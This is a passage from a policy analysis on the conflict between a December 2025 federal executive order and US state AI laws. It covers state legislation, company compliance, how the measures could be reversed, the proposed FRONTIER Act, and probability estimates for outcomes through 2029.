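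In June 2025, before the order existed, California assemblywoman Tasha Boerner pulled a bill that would have required internet providers to offer $15 plans. She thought new federal rules put the state's $1.86 billion in broadband money at risk.

### Laws that passed anyway

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order. Orrick notes that the act gives frontier developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The legislature amended it in the spring of 2026, but Hochul's office had set out those changes when the act became law, so they are weak evidence of the effect of later federal pressure.

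Illinois went further than New York or California by requiring frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told Levy of the Associated Press. Only one legislator voted against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images.

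In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several more laws. SB 813 establishes how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Another group of laws protects children, partly by limiting chatbot sessions (Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). On 30 September, Newsom approved limits on using AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers, which gave unions much of what they had asked for (Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

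Republican-led states also passed AI laws, mostly on narrower subjects. Eight of the 14 companion chatbot laws that Brennen counted by July came from states where Republicans hold the governorship and both legislative chambers. Iowa restricted health insurers' use of AI, the subject Luneau gave up in Louisiana, and Nebraska regulated AI-adjusted prices. In March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)).

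State laws have become narrower overall. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination. No state outside California, New York and Illinois has come close to a full frontier-model law, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from such laws.

### How much of the retreat is due to the order

States began moving toward narrower laws before the order. Newsom vetoed a much stricter frontier-model bill in September 2024, and Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill resembling Colorado's in March 2025. Colorado's governor had wanted changes since 2024. Legislators also had a separate reason to take an interest in chatbots, because parents had sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. Brennen suggests that the order still steered legislators toward child safety and data centers by listing them among the subjects Congress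 should leave to the states. That is plausible, because legislators could treat the list as a sign of what the White House would tolerate, even though the list does not limit the task force.

If the threat to broadband money had driven the national numbers, states with larger allocations should have passed fewer AI laws. At mid-year, BEAD allocations averaged $742 million in states with a new AI law and $921 million in states without one. But a few large states account for most of that gap. Counting California among the states with new laws changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen's article assigns these two figures to the wrong groups, as adding California's $1.86 billion to the other 29 states shows.) Also leaving out the four states without a regular session lowers the second average to about $810 million, mainly because it removes Texas's $3.3 billion. The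 remaining difference is too small to mean much, and total allocations are only a rough guide to the leftover money at risk.

The evidence for individual bills is better because sponsors explained their decisions, but those bills might have failed anyway. MultiState says that less than 15 percent of state bills become law on average, so about one of Louisiana's seven would be expected to pass. Business Report's *Louisiana AI bills are facing pushback from industry advocates* describes how business groups fought the state's broader AI proposals during the same session. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank close to Landry, also wanted legislators to back off. Henry had heard separate worries about regulating tools that hospitals and other businesses already use. Utah's HB 286 is a stronger case because its unanimous committee vote suggests it had a good chance of passing.

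Industry money gave legislators another reason for caution. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI rules. The fund spent heavily against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress.

The effect of state budgets is harder to separate from that of federal pressure. A state short of money may reject a bill because of the cost of enforcement, but it also has more reason to fear losing a federal grant. Luneau and Vincent Cox both cited the federal money, and neither mentioned the cost of enforcing their bills.

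Florida shows how hard it can be to tell why a bill failed. The state Senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. Perez and DeSantis had also been fighting over budgets and immigration since early 2025, so Perez might have blocked the bill even without an executive order. Brad Carson, who runs an AI policy group, told Bloomberg Government that the people giving way were those who "occupy a choke point", such as a governor or a speaker (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026)). His account also fits Louisiana and helps explain why the pressure worked mainly where Trump's allies held those positions.

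### What companies did

Companies have mostly kept complying with state laws. The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) told clients that "multistate compliance is your operating reality" until Congress acts. Big firms can manage this more easily than small ones. A KPMG adviser told S&P Global that the firm had not significantly changed the AI governance framework it introduced in 2023, despite thousands of proposed rule changes since then.

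xAI complied with Minnesota's ban while suing to overturn it. According to eWeek, the company disabled its chatbot Grok's ability to "nudify" photos for users in Minnesota and added restrictions that applied only there. It also reported a rise of more than 10 percent in its moderation of image-editing requests from the state. This gives the administration a real example of the patchwork it warns about, a single product that works differently on either side of a state line. It also weakens the claim that one strict state sets the rules for everyone, since xAI had the changes in place within about five weeks of the law taking effect and did not have to apply them elsewhere.

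Disclosure laws can benefit people in other states, because people in Utah can read a safety protocol published for California. Utah residents therefore lost less than it might seem when HB 286 failed, at least for the frontier developers that California already covers. They did lose the chance to have their own attorney general enforce the rules.

AI companies disagree on how much the states should do. Andreessen Horowitz wants a federal standard that displaces most state rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the proposed ten-year moratorium in June 2025, calling it "too blunt", but favored a federal transparency standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois frontier bill after opposing earlier state bills, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by the start-up advocacy group Engine. A company that cannot get a federal law has good reason to prefer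 similar state laws, and Illinois built on rules that OpenAI already had to follow in California.

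## How would a later administration or Congress undo these measures or make them last?

A new president who opposed the December 2025 order could take a few months to cancel most of what it has produced. Statutes and appellate rulings last much longer, but by early December 2026 the administration had not obtained either one against a state AI law.

| Tool | Time to make | Who can undo it, and how fast | What survives |
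|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Days to weeks | A new president, on the first day | Steps that agencies have already finished |
| Policy statement | Months | The agency, in weeks or months | Changes that companies made while it was in force |
| Litigation position | Days to months | The Justice Department, with a new filing | Rulings already issued, and companies' own lawsuits |
| Funding condition | Months | The agency at once for new grants, more slowly for signed ones | Promises in signed agreements, sometimes for over ten years |
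| Notice-and-comment rule | One to three years | The agency, with another rule that takes as long, or a court | The rule itself until then |
| Consent judgment | Days to months, with a willing state | A judge, if circumstances change, in months or years | The ban on enforcing that particular law |
| Appellate ruling | One to three years from the first filing | The full appeals court or the Supreme Court, often never | A precedent that binds lower courts in the region |
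| Statute | Usually years | Congress with a new law, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | The text, even if officials enforce it weakly |

Most measures that take a long time to make are hard to undo. Officials can put funding conditions and consent judgments in place within months, but these may still bind a state for years.

### Orders, statements and lawsuits

A president can revoke an executive order without giving reasons, and nobody has a right to keep one in force. Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Revocation usually ends unfinished work too. Biden's Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, and it never took effect.

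A policy statement takes a little longer to withdraw because the FTC has to vote. After Biden took office in 2021, Democrats did not gain a majority on the commission until mid-June. Two weeks later they voted 3 to 2 to rescind a 2015 statement on unfair competition. A president who fired the Republican commissioners, as Trump fired the two Democrats in March 2025, would not have to wait for a majority. The FTC could also withdraw a statement without seeking public comment. The Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency need not seek comments to change its interpretation of a regulation, since the law did not require them for the original interpretation. The law exempts policy statements in the same way.

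Government lawyers can change their position in a lawsuit by telling the court, but they cannot end a company's own case. After the Justice Department dropped its suit against California's net neutrality law in 2021, internet providers continued theirs. If a new attorney general withdrew the department from the Colorado case, xAI could likewise continue on its own.

### Why an agency must explain a reversal

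In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's transportation secretary required carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts. Under President Ronald Reagan, the Transportation Department canceled the rule in 1981, reasoning that it might save few lives because most carmakers would install automatic belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously found the cancellation arbitrary because the department had not considered requiring airbags alone. The department had to start again, and in 1984 it adopted a rule allowing a mix of devices, which later preempted Alexis Geier's lawsuit against Honda.

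Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, wrote that an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis for an executive agency's reappraisal" of its rules. The law still lets agencies change course for political reasons if they also give reasons based on the evidence and the statute. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), which concerned the agency's stricter policy on single swear words on television, the Court held 5 to 4 that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must acknowledge the change and have good reasons for it. The agency must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

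People's reliance on a policy can protect it even if it was made by memo. In 2012 the Obama administration issued a memo that protected people from deportation and let them work if they had come to the country illegally as children. Trump's first administration tried to end the program in 2017, when about 700,000 people were enrolled. The Supreme Court blocked the attempt by 5 to 4 in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), because officials had ignored enrollees' reliance on the program and had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the other benefits.

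An FTC statement on AI would be easier to withdraw because it gives no company a permit or a status. A binding FCC disclosure rule would be harder to repeal because a later commission would have to propose the repeal, answer comments and defend the result in court, much as EPA had to do to withdraw or restore California's car waiver.

The Congressional Review Act, which Congress used against California's newest car waivers, also gives a new Congress a faster way to undo rules that agencies reported in roughly the last five months of the previous Congress. In early 2029, Congress could therefore cancel an FCC rule on AI completed in the fall of 2028. To avoid this, the agency would probably have to propose its rule by the middle of 2027. The act also covers some informal guidance, and in 2018 Congress used it to cancel a five-year-old bulletin on car loans.

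### Promises in grant agreements

New leaders at an agency can immediately drop a condition from future grants. Agreements that states have already signed run for their full term unless both sides amend them. A friendlier NTIA would presumably agree to release California from Term 50, the state's promise not to enforce net neutrality or price rules against companies building BEAD networks.

The NTIA's approval might not be enough to free a state from its promise not to enforce a law, because the promise is also in the state's own contracts with internet providers. If California started enforcing its law against Comcast in 2029 with the NTIA's approval, Comcast could still sue for breach of contract. An AI condition also written into a state's contracts would last longer than the administration that wrote it. The non-enforcement agreements suggested in the December 2025 order are weaker because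 they last only as long as the grant.

Congress can protect grants by law. Senators Michael Bennet and John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed an amendment to a 2026 spending bill to limit agencies' power to terminate or renegotiate federal awards, according to the Senate record on GovInfo. Similar wording would stop an agency from adding an AI condition to money it had already awarded, but it would not help a state still applying for a grant.

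### Judgments and precedents

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) lets a judge reopen a final judgment. A party that alleges a mistake or fraud must ask within one year. A state bound by a consent judgment would more likely use the provision for orders whose continued application "is no longer equitable", which has no fixed deadline.

*Horne v. Flores* (2009) makes such requests somewhat easier to win. Families in Nogales, Arizona, had won a ruling in 2000 that the state spent too little on teaching English to students who did not speak it. Some state officials welcomed the ruling because it pushed legislators to spend more. Others later asked for the court's orders to be lifted and lost in the lower courts. The Supreme Court sent the case back by 5 to 4, holding that the lower courts should have considered everything that had changed since 2000, including new federal education law. Justice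 Samuel Alito warned that such orders can "bind state and local officials to the policy preferences of their predecessors".

If a state attorney general agreed to a judgment against an AI law, a successor could quote that warning. To undo the judgment, the successor would probably need a real change in the law or the facts, not just a dislike of the deal. The most useful change would be a Supreme Court decision rejecting the theory behind the judgment. The state legislature could more simply pass a different law that the judgment does not cover.

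A later administration cannot withdraw an appellate ruling. Later panels of the same appeals court and every district judge in its region must follow it. Even if the winning side changes its mind and settles, the opinion normally stands, as the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage v. Bonner Mall* (1994). The Obama administration won *Arizona v. United States*, which is now the best precedent Trump's Justice Department has for suing a state. Losses last just as long, so the FCC still has to contend with *Mozilla*.

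### What the White House and the sponsors want from Congress

Congress could settle much of this with a statute, which the White House requested in its framework of 20 March 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), the statute would preempt state AI laws that the administration considers unduly burdensome but leave states their traditional powers over fraud, child protection and consumer protection. By June, the White House was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms protect minors, in exchange for preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn led the talks, which had not produced a public text.

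Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote their own bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that groups representing industry, labor and civil society all objected, and that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". LawAI, the research group where Charlie Bullock works, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but advised Congress not to pass it unless it narrowed preemption and somewhat strengthened federal powers.

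The sponsors largely took that advice on preemption. They and four colleagues, three members from each party in all, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains the duties that would replace state ones. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would have to publish a safety framework and pass an independent audit every year. The largest developers would also need a federally licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously. The Commerce Department could restrict a model for up to 90 days at a time if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

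Section 9(b) of the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois frontier-model law as statutes the ban is meant to cover. California could argue that SB 53 is not "new" because it is older than the federal act, and judges give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the text.

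The FRONTIER Act's savings clauses, which list the state laws it would leave alone, cover generally applicable law, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and a state's own purchases. Colorado's law on hiring and lending decisions, which succeeded the only state law that the December 2025 order names, would almost certainly survive. So would Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images and California's law on training data.

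Some cases would be harder to sort. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about advertising, health data, minors and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users. An inquiry into false advertising clearly falls under generally applicable law. A company could argue that a demand to change how it trains a model against sycophancy does not, although sycophancy would seldom count as a catastrophic risk under the bill. Broadband Breakfast asked whether the clauses for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

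State attorneys general could enforce the federal act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would help the law last, because a president who disliked it could not stop California or New York from suing. But a new under secretary of commerce would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Commerce Department missed its deadlines under the December 2025 order, and it could also miss its deadlines for these requirements or set them very low.

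### Floor preemption

On 19 November Trahan proposed a version with floor preemption, which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal deadline for reporting a safety incident were 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive under Trahan's version but not under the July bill.

Other comparisons would be less obvious. One state might require an audit every two years by inspectors with full access to a company's records, while the federal audit is annual but more limited. Someone has to decide which is more protective. Federal health privacy rules define in detail when a state law is "more stringent" and leave the decision mostly to the courts. Congress could instead give the decision to the Commerce Department, but then each administration could reach a different answer, as with California's car waivers.

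A floor also removes much of what companies hoped to gain, because a developer would still have to follow the strictest state's rules, which is what the White House complains about. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, praised it for setting uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork. Floor preemption would mainly raise standards in states that have no law. It would ease compliance only if the strict states accepted the federal standard as good enough.

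Support for a federal AI law is broader than support for preemption. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders to regulate AI quickly and keep the states' ability to oversee the industry. Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison went further, insisting that the law must not preempt state regulation and must let attorneys general enforce it, according to his office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

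### A Democratic Congress and Trump's remarks

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, who had held 53 (NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the FRONTIER Act will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote, but they will lack the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. He told a podcast that he would become "Mr. Veto" and that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

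Republicans will lose the budget procedure they tried to use for the 2025 moratorium, because it depends on controlling both chambers. Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the Commerce Department's missing list of state laws and its correspondence about broadband money. They will also have influence over the annual spending bills, which Trump needs. A yearly rider like the one that protects medical marijuana could bar the Justice Department from funding suits against state AI laws, or stop Commerce from attaching AI conditions to grants.

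Democrats do not agree on what to pass. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a June split between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. A leading House Democrat undercut the bipartisan draft, and a House Democratic panel was already preparing AI policies for a Democratic majority. Even narrow bills move slowly. One that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it at that stage in August.

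Trump's position has been flexible enough to allow a deal. In September he accepted that some regulation might be needed but did not name any. "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," he told reporters in Ireland, while blaming "negative forces" for warnings about AI (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)). In early November he said AI's risks were manageable and he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)).

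Ten days later Trump spoke against "robust" regulation that would "stifle" the industry (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026)). This was not necessarily a reversal, because he was addressing foreign leaders, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the speech as a rejection of global rules. A light federal statute that displaced state laws would be consistent with everything he said.

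### The rest of this term

The December 2025 order has about a 90 percent chance of staying in force until January 2029. If it ends sooner, the most likely reason is that Trump replaces it after signing a statute.

Congress has about a 25 percent chance of passing a law by then that displaces at least part of the state frontier-model laws. Sponsors in both parties have a text, large developers want one standard, and Trump seems willing to sign something. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but expected no quick result. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), published on the law and security site Lawfare, sees a federal standard as possible but does not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. The main obstacle is that Democrats want a federal minimum that states can exceed, while the White House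 wants to limit what states may do. The broad preemption the White House first asked for has perhaps a 5 percent chance of passing.

States are most likely to lose in court on free speech grounds. xAI's appeals over California's training-data law and Minnesota's nudification ban are pending, and the Eighth Circuit has put Minnesota's law on hold. There is about a 60 percent chance that a federal appeals court rules against a state AI law on First Amendment grounds by January 2029. The chance that one finds a state AI law preempted by an FTC or FCC measure is below 5 percent, since neither agency has adopted such a measure and both lack clear authority.

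A state has about a 10 percent chance of losing broadband money because of its AI law. The chance is low because Commerce had missed its deadline by almost nine months, several Republican senators wanted the money spent, and Democrats will soon be able to investigate. The White House will probably keep calling Republican legislators, as it did in Utah and Louisiana, because the calls take little effort.

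### After January 2029

This far out, each party has a roughly even chance of winning the 2028 presidential election. Midterm results are a poor guide to the outcome; for example, Republicans won the House in 2010 but lost the presidential race in 2012. Some Republicans, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, oppose preempting state AI laws, so the chance that the next president will want to continue the policy is about 40 percent.

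There is about an 85 percent chance that a like-minded successor would keep the order or issue a similar one. More importantly, it would give agencies more time to defend their rules in court. Trump's 2019 action against California's car rules never got a ruling because the government changed while the cases were pending, but an FCC rule proposed in 2027 would have government lawyers willing to defend it until 2033. Even so, there is only about a 10 percent chance that a binding agency rule displaces a major state AI law and survives in court by then, because more time would not fix an agency's lack of authority.

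An opposing president would probably revoke the order within 100 days (85 percent) and withdraw any FTC statement within a year (75 percent). The Justice Department would almost certainly stop challenging state AI laws. The free-speech precedents and the promises in broadband agreements would remain. State bills that legislators shelved in 2026 would return only if a sponsor filed them again.

Several events would change these estimates. If Trump publicly endorsed a bill that a Democratic-controlled committee had approved, the chance of a preemption statute would rise above one half. If the Ninth Circuit upheld California's training-data law, the chance of a free-speech loss for the states would fall to about 45 percent, and SB 53 would be much safer. If Commerce published its list and attached a real condition to the remaining broadband money, the chance of a state losing funds would at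 least double. An FCC proposal before the summer of 2027 would matter more than one in 2028, because the agency could finish the rule in time to avoid cancellation by the next Congress.

### The same tools against states with lax rules

An administration that wanted stricter AI rules could try to use these tools against states that have few of them, but the lawsuits would be nearly useless. A state with no AI law has nothing for a judge to strike down, and the anti-commandeering rule stops the federal government from ordering it to pass one. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law, which limits the state's power to restrict computing, is a possible target, but it binds only Montana's government and doesn't protect companies from federal law.

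Grants would be a better way to influence state AI rules. In 2009 the Obama administration offered states $4.35 billion in competitive education grants and gave extra points for adopting common academic standards, and more than 40 states adopted the Common Core within a few years. A future agency could likewise score states higher for requiring AI audits. But the education grants produced a backlash, and in 2015 Congress barred the education secretary from using grants to press states on their standards.

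The FTC would have the simplest task. If a state shielded AI developers from lawsuits over their safety claims, the FTC could still sue a developer that advertised a model as safe while hiding test results that showed otherwise. It wouldn't need to preempt the state law.

Any power that courts grant to the current administration would also be available to a later one that wanted stricter AI rules. If a judge let the NTIA withhold broadband money from Colorado for regulating hiring software, a later NTIA could withhold it from Texas for regulating too little. This gives the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah, who opposed preemption by the FCC, a reason to want courts to read the agencies' powers narrowly.
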